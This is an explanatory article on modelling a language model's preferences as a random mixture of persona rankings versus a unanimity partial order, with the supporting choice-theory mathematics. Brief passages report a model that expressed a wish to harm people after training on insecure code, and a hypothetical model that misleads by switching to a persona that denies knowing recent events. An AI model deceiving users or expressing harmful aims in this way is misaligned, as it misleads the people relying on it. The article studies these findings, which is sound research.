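# Random utility mixtures and unanimity structures as models of language models that sample personas

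## What are the two readings of a model that samples personas?

A large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a computer program that continues text. The same model can write as a country doctor, a cynical columnist or a polite assistant, and it may give different answers when offered the same choice twice. Random utility mixtures and unanimity structures are two ways of describing what such a model prefers. In a random utility mixture, every answer comes from one of several characters, each of whom ranks all the options from best to worst and has a fixed probability of giving the answer. In a unanimity structure, the model prefers one option to another only if all the characters do, and where they disagree it has no preference. Both descriptions come from older theories of human choice, and both can be used without making claims about what happens inside the model.

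### From prompt to answer

A language model works with tokens, such as words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens w₁ … wₙ, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To generate text, a program starts with a prompt, usually a question or an instruction. It draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this until the answer ends. In an example from Stanford University teaching slides, the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and once the answer has reached "Charles", the most probable next token may well be "Darwin". Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, picture the possible continuations as a branching tree, with each run following a single path through it.

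Chance matters a good deal when a prompt asks for a choice, though it hardly matters on a question with one well-known answer. Suppose a prompt asks a model to say in one word whether to fund a clinic or a school, and the model gives "clinic" a probability of 0.6 and "school" 0.4. A program that always picked the most probable token would print "clinic" every time. Chat systems typically draw at random instead (a setting called temperature makes the draw more or less even), so over many fresh runs about 60% of the answers will be "clinic".

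Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, point out that tests of model preferences usually report an aggregate over many answers, while a user receives a single sampled response. The aggregate can look stable even if individual conversations differ in substance. The same 60/40 split could come from noise around one opinion or from two firm opinions, with the model expressing one in some samples and the other in the rest.

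### Personas and the Assistant

A persona is a character, with its own traits and preferences, that a language model can simulate in text. Models acquire personas as a by-product of pretraining, the first phase of training, in which they learn to predict how books, articles, code and forum threads continue. Predicting a speech by Barack Obama, for example, requires a model of Obama. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A model can continue the story plausibly only if it keeps track of what each of them wants.

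Marks and colleagues build on this observation in the persona selection model, a theory of AI assistants. They propose that a model learns to simulate many different characters during pretraining. During post-training, developers reinforce helpful and accurate answers and discourage harmful ones, which makes the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, more detailed. People who chat with a commercial AI system are mainly interacting with the Assistant, and its traits explain much of the system's behavior.

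Part of the evidence Marks and colleagues give is that training can change behavior it did not target. For example, a model that researchers trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this result by asking what sort of character would write such code. On their account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so the insecure code makes malicious characters more probable and conscientious ones less probable.

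A theory built around one Assistant can still leave room for several sets of preferences, because evidence about a character rarely settles everything about it, least of all its view on clinics and schools. Shanahan and colleagues had already described a dialogue system as producing a distribution over characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on. They were writing about models that had only been pretrained, and post-training may narrow the distribution much further. Chawla and colleagues suspect that post-training doesn't narrow it to a single character, because the pretraining text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and the people who give feedback in post-training also disagree with each other.

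For a finite cast of personas the idea has a simple formula:

P(y | x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · P(y | x, k)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, the persona weight wₖ(x) is the probability that persona k is the operative one, and P(y | x, k) is the probability that persona k would give answer y. *R²A* (2026), a paper on controlling personas while a model runs, has the same formula with an integral in place of the sum, and splits it into "selection" (which persona) and "realization" (what that persona does). The split is functional, so a model can satisfy the formula without having one component that picks a character and another that acts it out. The formula also leaves open whether any picking happens during a run and, if so, when.

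It is well established that one model can simulate characters with conflicting preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered the open model Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, recorded which task it chose to do, and fitted a utility score to each task. They repeated the measurement under different persona prompts. The scores of a persona prompted to be evil correlated negatively with those of the default Assistant (r = −0.146). Because the researchers prompted the model to adopt these personas, the experiment does not show that a model moves between characters without such instructions.

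Marks and colleagues are "overall unsure" how complete their account is. At one extreme, everything goal-directed in an AI assistant comes from the persona, and the underlying model is a neutral simulator. At the other, the model has its own aims and merely plays the Assistant. An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism switches between personas. They imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, and it learns to answer as Bob when asked about them. The system as a whole is then misleading, even though both personas are honest.

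One of their experiments shows how hard these possibilities are to tell apart. In the prompt, a user promises the model one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and the text breaks off just before the result. The model then continues the user's words, so the Assistant is not speaking. When heads led to a task the Assistant likes and tails to one it dislikes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants of the experiment, the model before post-training typically gave heads and tails nearly equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had evidently affected text outside its own lines. The model itself may have adopted those preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the other characters. The researchers regard both explanations as open. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, adds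 that longer and heavier post-training could make future AI systems less like personas.

### Preferences, ties and gaps

The notation x ≿ y means "x is at least as preferred as y". A chooser strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≿ y holds and y ≿ x does not. If both hold, the chooser is indifferent, which is a tie. If neither holds, the chooser has a preferential gap. Completeness requires that at least one of the two holds for every pair of options, so it allows ties and forbids gaps. Transitivity requires that if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z. For personas, a ranking is strict, complete and transitive, so it lists the options from best to worst without ties.

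*There are no coherence theorems* argues that being forced to choose between x and y does not make a chooser's preferences complete. Varying picks don't establish indifference, because a chooser with a preferential gap between x and y would also have to pick one and might also pick differently each time. *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (2009) denies that one-shot choices can ever distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, and looks at sequences of trades instead.

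The usual thought experiment for telling them apart is to improve one option slightly and see whether the preference changes. Suppose someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars each. If one pot gains a dollar, they will prefer it, and if it loses a dollar, they will prefer the other. Now suppose the choice is between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may have no preference between these either, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg, even though the dollar makes that option better than the egg alone.

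This sweetening test rests on transitivity. Let A⁺ be a slightly improved A. If A⁺ ≻ A and the chooser is indifferent between A and B, then A⁺ ≻ B. So if the chooser does not prefer A⁺ to B, they were not indifferent between A and B. Mandler (2025) reaches the same result by defining two options as tied when exactly the same options are better than each and exactly the same options are worse. Indifference requires every improvement, however small, to produce a preference. A single small improvement that fails to do so therefore rules out a tie, but one that succeeds is only weak evidence of a tie, since a large enough improvement produces a preference even where there was a preference gap. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) describe a person choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a poet. Law pays better, poetry is more fulfilling,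 and the person has no exact rate for trading one against the other, so an extra dollar of salary does not make them prefer law.

Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, report two objections to the view that such cases show real gaps. One is that one option is in fact better than, worse than or equal to the other, but people don't know which. The other is that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", so it is indeterminate which of the three relations holds. Both objections have force when the subject is the value of careers, but much less when the gap comes from a rule for combining several rankings, because we can check whether two given rankings agree about x and y, and the answer is not vague.

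### A clinic, a school and two personas

Suppose a charity asks a model how to spend some money. Option A is a grant to a clinic, and option B is a grant to a school. Option C splits the grant between them. Option A⁺ is the clinic grant with a small bonus added. The menu is the set of options offered in a given question. Suppose also that the model simulates only two personas when it replies.

| Option | Utility for persona 1 (weight 0.6) | Utility for persona 2 (weight 0.4) |
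|---|---|---|
| A⁺, clinic grant plus bonus | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| A, clinic grant | 10 | 0 |
| C, split grant | 7 | 7 |
| B, school grant | 0 | 10 |

Persona 1 ranks the options A⁺ ≻ A ≻ C ≻ B, and persona 2 ranks them B ≻ C ≻ A⁺ ≻ A. A ranking uses only the order of the utilities. Their sizes represent how much each persona cares, and neither reading uses them when the menu is just A and B.

On the mixture reading, each run draws persona 1 with probability 0.6 or persona 2 with probability 0.4, and the model gives the answer that persona ranks highest in the menu. Offered A and B, the model picks A in 60% of runs and B in 40%. Each answer expresses a full preference. Persona 1 wants the clinic badly and persona 2 wants the school just as badly, so the 60% measures how often persona 1 is drawn, not how strongly either persona prefers the clinic.

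A random utility mixture, as the term is used here, is a probability distribution over whole rankings. It is easy to confuse with an older explanation of varying choices, called the single-ranking noise model here, which gives each option a single score and adds random noise. If A scores a little above B, that model can also produce a 60/40 split, so telling the two apart takes choices from more than one pair of options. Chawla and colleagues, who argue for several orderings over one, use the name "random utility models" for the single-score version.

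On the unanimity reading, the model prefers x to y exactly when both personas do. Persona 1 ranks A above B and persona 2 ranks B above A, so the model has no preference between them. The four options make six pairs, and the personas agree on only one, ranking A⁺ above A. The model still gives an answer when asked about A and B, and it may still answer A in 60% of runs, but on this reading the percentages describe how the system picks an answer when the personas disagree and don't measure what it prefers.

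The sweetening test shows that the deadlock is not a tie. If A⁺ replaces A, an indifferent chooser would take the clinic every time. But Persona 2 still ranks the school far above the clinic with its bonus, so the personas disagree about A⁺ and B just as they did about A and B, and the unanimity relation has a gap here. In the mixture, the clinic's share likewise stays at 60% with or without the bonus. The test rules out indifference on both readings, so it cannot distinguish them.

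### What to attribute to the whole model

Both readings accept everything in the table, but they disagree about whether to call the mixture or the unanimity relation the model's preference. The mixture determines the unanimity relation because, as long as both weights are above zero, the personas unanimously prefer x to y exactly when the mixture picks x over y with probability 1. The weights can't be recovered from the unanimity relation, which would be the same if they were 0.99 and 0.01.

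The same question arises for groups of people. In the essay *Why Not Subagents?*, John and David order a pizza together. Both like sausage best and cheese least, but they disagree about how to rank the toppings in between. The essay treats the pair as one system with incomplete preferences, although each man's preferences are complete. If they tossed a coin each week to decide who orders, an outsider could just as well describe the pair as a mixture of two complete rankings.

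One argument for the mixture is that a model acts only in particular runs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model. He credits this entity with "quasi-desires", states that function roughly as desires do. If the preferences belong to that entity, a persona that wants the clinic in one conversation is no evidence of indecision in another. The argument is weaker when it moves from the run to the model, because "The model prefers the clinic" is false of 40% of its runs, and it is odd to attribute to the model as a whole a preference that the next run may contradict.

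The unanimity reading avoids this because it attributes to the model only the preferences that hold in every run. However, it is very sensitive to rare personas. If a persona with a weight of one in a million ranks A above A⁺, the only preference in the example disappears. Anyone who applies the reading therefore has to decide which personas count, since the definition doesn't specify this.

Shanahan and colleagues would object to the question itself. In their view, a simulated character can appear to have preferences, but the simulator has none of its own, and it is a mistake to look for its true voice behind the characters. Chawla and colleagues say only that a model behaves *as if* preference orderings generated its choices, and they make no claim about the mechanism. The same qualification can apply to the unanimity relation. Such a description can fit a model's choices even if the simulator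 has no preferences.

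## What must choices look like if each run draws a complete ranking?

People, like language models, sometimes answer the same choice question differently on different occasions. Davidson and Marschak (1958) noted in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* that this happens even when all the relevant circumstances seem the same, and that most economic theory neglected it. Block and Marschak (1959) introduced the random utility model in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*. In this model, a chooser has a probability distribution over orderings instead of a single ordering. Such a distribution cannot produce every pattern of choice, so a researcher who samples a language model's answers to enough menus can check whether any random utility mixture fits them.

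### From rankings to choice probabilities

Let X be the full set of options, and suppose it is finite. Three options have 6 possible rankings, four have 24, and n options have n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1. A random utility mixture gives every ranking r a weight μ(r), which may be zero, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of choosing x from a menu S is the total weight of the rankings that put x above everything else in S:

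P(x, S) = Σ μ(r), summed over the rankings r that put x on top of S

Personas that rank the options identically count as one ranking, whose weight is the sum of their weights. The word "utility" comes from an equivalent version of the model, in which each draw gives every option a random utility and the chooser takes the option with the highest utility. Saito (2017), in *Axiomatizations of the Mixed Logit Model*, credits Block and Marschak with showing the equivalence.

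The same weights have to apply to every menu. If they could change between menus, any choices would fit, because a different set of weights could match the shares in each menu. A language model's persona weights may depend on the menu, in which case the restrictions below need not hold.

Without the clinic grant with the bonus, the charity example has three options, A, B and C. Persona 1 has the ranking A ≻ C ≻ B and weight 0.6, and persona 2 has the ranking B ≻ C ≻ A and weight 0.4. Their choices from every menu with at least two options are as follows.

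| Menu | A, clinic grant | B, school grant | C, split grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 0.6 | 0.4 | not offered |
| {A, C} | 0.6 | not offered | 0.4 |
| {B, C} | not offered | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Economists apply this formula to two situations. McFadden (2005), in *Revealed stochastic preference*, applies it to a population in which each member maximizes their own preferences, so μ(r) is the share of people with ranking r. Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, follows Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden in applying it to one person who has a set of orderings and makes each decision using one drawn at random. A language model can fit either description, because its runs may count as a population of choosers or as successive decisions by one chooser whose ranking changes. The two would differ if the same chooser answered several questions, because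 a member of the population would keep one ranking and the changing chooser might not. If each run answers only one question, the choice probabilities are the same.

### Adding an option never raises another option's share

The simplest restriction on a mixture is regularity. If S is part of a larger menu T, and x is in S, then

P(x, T) ≤ P(x, S)

This follows from the definition. A ranking that puts x on top of T also puts x on top of S, since every rival in S is also in T. Every ranking that counts towards P(x, T) therefore counts towards P(x, S). In the table, adding C to {A, B} leaves both shares unchanged, while adding B to {A, C} cuts C's share from 0.4 to zero. If adding the split grant had raised the clinic's share from 60% to 70%, perhaps because the compromise made the clinic look like the bolder choice, no set of personas with fixed rankings and fixed weights could produce that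 increase.

With three options and data from every menu, regularity is the only restriction, but with four options it is not enough. Suppose a model chooses A over B in 50% of runs. Adding C to the menu cuts A's share to 40%, adding D instead also cuts it to 40%, and adding both cuts it to 20%. Regularity allows each of these falls, but a mixture of rankings can't produce all of them. Adding C removes from A's share the runs whose ranking puts A above B but C above A, which are 10% of all runs. Adding D likewise removes 10%. Adding both removes only the runs that C or D would remove alone, which are at most 20% of all runs, so A's share must be at least 30%.

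### The Block–Marschak sums

The same kind of counting gives every restriction on a mixture when the data cover all menus. To find the weight of the rankings that place C and D above A, and A above B, we start with the weight of the rankings that put A on top of {A, B}. We then subtract the weight of those that put A on top of {A, B, C} and the weight of those that put A on top of {A, B, D}. This subtracts the rankings that put A first among all four twice, so we add their weight back once. In the last example the result is 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.1, which is impossible because a weight can't be negative.

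The general formula, for an option x in a menu S, is

K(x, S) = Σ (−1)^|T∖S| P(x, T), summed over all menus T that contain S

Here |T∖S| is the number of options in T that are not in S, so the signs alternate as the menu T grows. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, interprets each sum K(x, S) as the total weight of the rankings that place everything outside S above x and everything else in S below it.

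For the split grant C there are four sums, one for each menu that contains it.

| Sum | Calculation | Value | Rankings it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| K(C, {A, B, C}) | 0 | 0 | C first: C ≻ A ≻ B and C ≻ B ≻ A |
| K(C, {A, C}) | 0.4 − 0 | 0.4 | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| K(C, {B, C}) | 0.6 − 0 | 0.6 | A ≻ C ≻ B |
| K(C, {C}) | 1 − 0.4 − 0.6 + 0 | 0 | C last: A ≻ B ≻ C and B ≻ A ≻ C |

The 1 in the last row is the probability of choosing C when it is the only option. We can recover both personas from the choice probabilities alone, as the table shows. C is in the middle of the ranking in every run, below the school in 40% and below the clinic in the other 60%. Since these two weights add up to 1, no other ranking can have any weight.

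Block and Marschak showed that every one of these sums is zero or more if the choices come from a mixture. In 1978 the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse. Together the two results give the theorem that usually carries Falmagne's name: given choice probabilities for every menu, a random utility mixture that fits them exists exactly when

K(x, S) ≥ 0 for every menu S and every x in S

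A later proof by Samuel Fiorini shows how to build the mixture. Each ranking corresponds to a path from the full set of options to the empty set, along which the options are removed one at a time, best first. The proof treats K(x, S) as the amount that flows from the set S to the set that remains when x is removed. Because the choice probabilities in each menu add up to 1, the amount that flows into any intermediate set equals the amount that flows out. In the charity example, 0.4 flows from {A, B, C} to {A, C} when B is removed, and then 0.4 flows on to {A} when C is removed. If none of the flows is negative, the whole flow splits into these paths, and the amount on each path is the weight of its ranking.

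With n options, there are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ sums to check, or 12 for three options, 32 for four and 5,120 for ten. With real data, the probabilities are estimates from a limited number of runs, so a sum slightly below zero may be due to chance, and a researcher needs a statistical test.

### When only some menus have data

Ten options form 1,013 menus of at least two options. Few experiments cover them all, and many use only pairs. This makes Falmagne's theorem hard to apply, because K(x, S) requires the choice probabilities for every menu that contains S. Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2023) explain in *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives* that the test still works if, for each menu in the data, the data also include every menu that contains it. Data on pairs alone don't meet this requirement when there are three or more options.

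Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition that works for any set of menus. Make a list of menus, with repeats if desired, and pick one option from each: x₁ from S₁, x₂ from S₂, and so on up to xₘ from Sₘ. The condition is that, for every such list,

P(x₁, S₁) + … + P(xₘ, Sₘ) ≤ the largest number of these picks that any one ranking would make

*Introductory notes on stochastic rationality* (Border, 2007) gives a short proof that every mixture satisfies the inequality. The left side is the average number of picks on the list that a randomly drawn ranking would make, and an average can't exceed the maximum.

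The harder half of the theorem is that choices satisfying the condition always come from some mixture. Stoye (2018), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, proves this geometrically in one paragraph. He writes each ranking's choices as a row of ones and zeros, with one entry for each option in each menu, and treats the row as a point in space. The mixtures are the weighted averages of these points, and they fill a solid with flat faces. If the observed probabilities lie outside the solid, a flat surface separates them from it, and the numbers describing this surface can be turned into a list that violates the condition. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) extends the theorem to infinite sets of options.

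For pairs, the most useful lists go round in a circle: x from {x, y}, y from {y, z}, and z from {x, z}. No ranking can make all three picks, since x would have to be above y, y above z and z above x. Two is the most it can manage, so

P(x, {x, y}) + P(y, {y, z}) + P(z, {x, z}) ≤ 2

If a model made each of these picks 75% of the time, the total would be 2.25, and the researcher could reject every mixture without offering all three options together. Stoye reports that these triangle inequalities are the only restrictions on pairwise choices among up to five options. They still apply to pairs drawn from larger sets, but finding a complete list of inequalities with no redundant ones has been an open problem since the 1980s, according to Kono and colleagues.

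A computer can also look for a mixture directly by solving a linear program, described by Border, with one unknown weight for each ranking and one equation for each observed probability. The program has a solution exactly when a mixture fits, but ten options already require 3,628,800 unknowns. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. One part of their method treats the probabilities for the missing menus as unknowns too. A mixture fits the incomplete data exactly when some values of these unknowns make all the Block–Marschak sums non-negative. On a dataset with 25 options, their software cut the time for a full statistical test from 57 hours to 25 minutes. They also used their methods to reject the mixture for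 two language models.

Passing a test on a few menus is weaker evidence than passing on all of them, and it may leave the personas largely unknown. Suppose a researcher has only the choice shares for the three pairs in the charity example. The two personas fit those shares, and they never choose the split grant, C, from the full menu. But a mixture with weight 0.2 on A ≻ C ≻ B, 0.4 on B ≻ A ≻ C and 0.4 on C ≻ A ≻ B fits them too, and it chooses C from the full menu 40% of the time. Weighted averages of the two mixtures also fit and can give any share between 0 and 40%, so the researcher can't tell from the pairs alone whether C is everyone's second choice or the favorite of a large minority.

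Data can also be missing for some options within a menu. Kono and colleagues give the example of a transport researcher who can count bus and train passengers from company revenues but can't tell walkers from drivers. In this case the Block–Marschak sums for the visible options can all be non-negative even though no mixture fits. For a mixture to fit, the data must also satisfy inequalities that compare these sums with each other. Researchers often merge the missing options into one category, "other", and may then overlook these inequalities.

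### One ranking with noise

The single-ranking noise model is a much more restrictive special case. The noise on each option's score u(x) is independent of the noise on the others and has the same distribution, and the option with the highest total wins. The psychologist Louis Thurstone's version, with bell-shaped noise, dates from 1927. Bower, in *A Consideration of Two Combination Rules*, presents it as one of two major theories of how the strengths of competing responses combine into a choice probability. The Bradley–Terry model uses a slightly different noise distribution, and its extension to larger menus is the logit formula:

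P(x, S) = exp(u(x)) / Σ exp(u(y)), summed over all y in S

Each draw of the noise puts the options in some order, so the model is a mixture of rankings. But it can't represent noise that is correlated across options, as in the charity example, where the clinic does unusually well in the same runs in which the school does unusually badly. If the model allowed the noise to be correlated in arbitrary ways, it could represent any mixture of rankings.

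In pairwise choices, the two models differ in whether they must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if x is chosen over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, then x is chosen over z at least as often as the larger of those two shares. The single-ranking noise model always satisfies it, because the probability of choosing x over y depends only on the gap u(x) − u(y), rises with that gap, and is one half when the gap is zero. The two majorities therefore imply u(x) ≥ u(y) ≥ u(z), so the gap between x and z is at least as large as either of the other two, and x is chosen over z at least as often as the condition requires.

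The two charity personas barely satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The clinic beats the split grant, the split grant beats the school, and the clinic beats the school, each in 60% of runs. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, fitted to the first two pairs, both predict about 69% for the last pair because its gap in scores is twice as large. Both models therefore fail here, even though the pairwise choices have a clear order. On the full menu, the logit formula fitted to the same two pairs gives the split grant about 32% of choices, but neither persona ever chooses it.

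A cycle of majorities rules out the single-ranking noise model altogether. Give a weight of one third to each of these rankings:

a ≻ b ≻ c

b ≻ c ≻ a

c ≻ a ≻ b

Two of the three personas put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a, so each of these choices has a probability of 2/3. Strong stochastic transitivity would require a to beat c at least 2/3 of the time, but a beats c only 1/3 of the time. Each persona is consistent, and the cycle appears only in their combined choices. A researcher who found such a cycle in a language model's answers therefore could not conclude that any single answer came from incoherent preferences.

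Border considers a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability α, and shows that a mixture of rankings can produce these probabilities if and only if α is between 1/3 and 2/3. The upper bound comes from the triangle inequality, 3α ≤ 2, and the lower bound comes from the same inequality applied to the reverse cycle. For any α in this range, putting a weight of α − 1/3 on each of the three rankings above and 2/3 − α on each of their reversals produces the cycle.

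It matters that the noise has the same distribution for every option, because independent noise of different shapes can produce a cycle, though a weaker one. For example, three fair three-sided dice with faces {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7} all average 5, yet the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

The mixture and the logit formula also give different predictions when the menu gains a near-copy of an option. Suppose we add A⁺, the clinic grant with a small bonus, to the menu {A, B}. Persona 1 switches from A to A⁺ and persona 2 still wants the school, B, so B keeps its 40%. Under the logit formula, the odds between A and B stay at 3 to 2 whatever else is on the menu. If A⁺ has almost the same score as A, B's share therefore falls to about 25% because the clinic now appears twice. Economists call this the red bus/blue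 bus problem, after an example in which a commuter's bus company paints half its buses a second color.

A persona may be noisy, with a favorite that it doesn't always choose. A mixture of such personas still falls within the general model, because each noisy persona is itself a mixture of rankings. Saito proves that mixtures of logit choosers are exactly the random utility mixtures whose Block–Marschak sums are all strictly positive. Two noisy personas can produce the same choices as many perfectly consistent ones, so a good fit is only weak evidence of how many personas a model has.

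### Different personas with the same choices

Even with exact probabilities for every menu, the weights on the rankings may remain unknown. For up to three options they are unique. For four, Turansick discusses a counterexample that the mathematician Peter Fishburn published in 1998, with two distributions:

- half a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d and half b ≻ a ≻ d ≻ c
- half a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c and half b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ d

Suppose a and b are the clinic and the school, and c and d are a museum and a theatre that all the personas like less. Under both distributions, when the clinic and the school are both on the menu, each is chosen half the time, whatever else is on it. When only one of them is on the menu, it is always chosen. When the menu has just the museum and the theatre, each is chosen half the time. These cases cover every menu with more than one option, so the two distributions give the same choice probabilities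 on every menu, although they have no ranking in common.

The choices don't show which tastes go together. In the first distribution, the persona that favors the clinic also favors the museum, while in the second it favors the theatre. No persona chooses the museum or the theatre when the clinic or the school is on the menu, so no single choice reveals both of a persona's preferences. Two answers from the same run would reveal them if the same persona gave both.

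Turansick shows that every failure of uniqueness has this form. A different distribution produces the same choices exactly when two rankings in the original distribution share a set of top options but order both that set and the remaining options differently. The two charity personas don't meet this condition, even with A⁺ included. Persona 1 ranks A⁺ ≻ A ≻ C ≻ B and persona 2 ranks B ≻ C ≻ A⁺ ≻ A, so their top one, top two and top three options are never the same set. Complete data on the four options would therefore identify both personas and their weights. Identification becomes less likely with more personas. If there are at least four options and every ranking has positive weight, as in the logit formula, the weights are never unique.

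This ambiguity does not affect the unanimity relation, which depends only on which pairwise choices have probability 1. In both of Fishburn's distributions, every ranking puts a and b above c and d, but the rankings disagree about the order of a and b and about the order of c and d.

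## What does it mean to prefer only what every persona prefers?

If ≻ₖ stands for persona k's ranking, the formal definition of the unanimity relation is

x ≻ y exactly when x ≻ₖ y for every persona k

where k covers every persona with a positive weight. When the rankings belong to different people, economists call the same relation Pareto dominance.

### Why the relation is transitive but rarely complete

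The relation ≻ is a strict partial order, which means it is transitive and asymmetric. If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then every persona ranks x above y and y above z. Each persona's ranking is transitive, so every persona also ranks x above z, and therefore x ≻ z. The relation can't contain both x ≻ y and y ≻ x, because every persona would have to rank x above y and y above x.

Unanimity is a partial order, so unlike majority voting it can't produce cycles. The three personas whose majority preferences formed a cycle don't all agree about any pair, so their unanimity relation is empty.

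The relation is complete only if all the personas have the same ranking, because two different rankings must disagree about at least one pair. Adding a persona can remove preferences from the relation but never add any. If ten personas had independent rankings, with every ranking equally likely, they would all agree about a given pair with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. Personas simulated by one model probably agree far more often, at least about options that differ only in quality.

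In the charity example, only one of the six pairs survives.

| Pair | Persona 1 prefers | Persona 2 prefers | Unanimity relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A⁺ and A | A⁺ | A⁺ | A⁺ ≻ A |
| A⁺ and B | A⁺ | B | no preference |
| A⁺ and C | A⁺ | C | no preference |
| A and B | A | B | no preference |
| A and C | A | C | no preference |
| B and C | C | B | no preference |

The sweetening test has already shown that there is a gap between A and B. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, follow Mandler in defining two options as tied when they compare the same way with every other option. By that test there is also a gap between A⁺ and B, because A⁺ is preferred to A but B is not preferred to A.

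The test counts B and C as tied because neither is above or below anything else on the list, although each persona has a firm preference between them. The tie disappears if we add B⁺, the school grant with a small bonus. Both personas rank B⁺ above B, but persona 1 still ranks C above B⁺. Anyone who uses this test on a language model should therefore include slightly improved versions of the options. Otherwise, the test may count two options as tied when the personas disagree about which is better.

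### From a partial order back to rankings

Every set of rankings produces a partial order, and every partial order is the unanimity relation of some set of rankings. The proof of the second claim relies on extending a partial order to a complete ranking that keeps all its preferences. For a finite number of options, we can build this ranking from the top down by repeatedly picking an option to which no remaining option is preferred. Such an option always exists because a partial order has no cycles. Szpilrajn (1930), in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*, proved that such a ranking exists for infinite sets as well.

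A single ranking of this kind also orders the pairs that the partial order leaves open, so recovering the partial order takes rankings that disagree about those pairs. If x and y are an open pair, we can add x ≻ y to the partial order, along with whatever transitivity then requires. This can't create a cycle, because a cycle would mean that y ≻ x was already there. Extending the enlarged order gives a ranking with x above y, and adding y ≻ x instead gives one with y above x. Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, collect two such rankings for every open pair. Every ranking in the collection contains the original preferences, and for each open pair some rankings put x above y and others put y above x, so their unanimity relation is the original partial order.

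Very different personas can produce the same order. Of the 24 rankings of the charity's four options, 12 put A⁺ above A. The two original personas produce the relation in the table, and so do these two:

- B ≻ A⁺ ≻ A ≻ C
- C ≻ A⁺ ≻ A ≻ B

Neither of these personas ranks the clinic first, with or without the bonus. All 12 rankings together produce the same relation.

Dushnik and Miller call the smallest number of rankings needed to produce a partial order its dimension. The charity relation has dimension two. They prove that every dimension is possible, and their construction for dimension three uses six options: a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂ and b₃. Each b is preferred to the two a's that have a different number, and there are no other preferences. For a₁ and b₁ to be an open pair, some persona must rank a₁ above b₁. That persona can't also rank a₂ above b₂, because that would create the cycle a₁ ≻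 b₁ ≻ a₂ ≻ b₂ ≻ a₁. The same holds for any two of the three numbered pairs, so each pair needs its own persona. If personas do produce a model's preferences, the pattern of missing preferences can therefore show that there are at least three different rankings, or four, or more, but it usually can't show that there are no others.

### Lotteries and sets of utilities

A persona's ranking of sure outcomes doesn't determine how it compares risky options. Persona 1 ranks the clinic above the split grant and the split grant above the school, but this ranking doesn't show whether it would give up the split grant for a coin toss between the clinic and the school. Expected utility theory assigns each outcome x a utility u(x) and ranks lotteries by their expected utility. A lottery p that produces x with probability p(x) has expected utility Σ p(x)u(x).

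John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its modern form, conceded in 1944 that a person may be unable to decide which of two alternatives they prefer. They thought that a theory that didn't assume people can always decide would need a utility with many dimensions, but they did not develop one. In 1962 Robert Aumann looked for a single utility function that agrees with every preference held by a person whose preferences are incomplete. Such a function also ranks the pairs the person can't decide between, so it can't be used to identify those pairs.

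Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, use a set U of utility functions instead. In their representation,

p ≿ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U

The chooser thus weakly prefers p to q when every utility in the set gives p at least as much expected utility as q. An earlier manuscript of the paper, under the pseudonym Manolo (2002), contains the full proof. The theorem states that such a set exists exactly when the preferences satisfy these axioms:

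- **Reflexivity and transitivity.** Every lottery is at least as preferred as itself, and if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
- **Independence.** If p ≿ q, then λp + (1 − λ)r ≿ λq + (1 − λ)r for every lottery r and every λ between 0 and 1. Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change the preference.
- **Continuity.** If the lotteries p₁, p₂, … approach p, the lotteries q₁, q₂, … approach q, and pₙ ≿ qₙ at every step, then p ≿ q.

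The theorem allows any finite set of outcomes, and also an infinite set if it forms a compact metric space. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, describe the axioms as the standard ones for expected utility, with completeness dropped and continuity slightly strengthened. The preferences are complete exactly when a single utility function can represent them.

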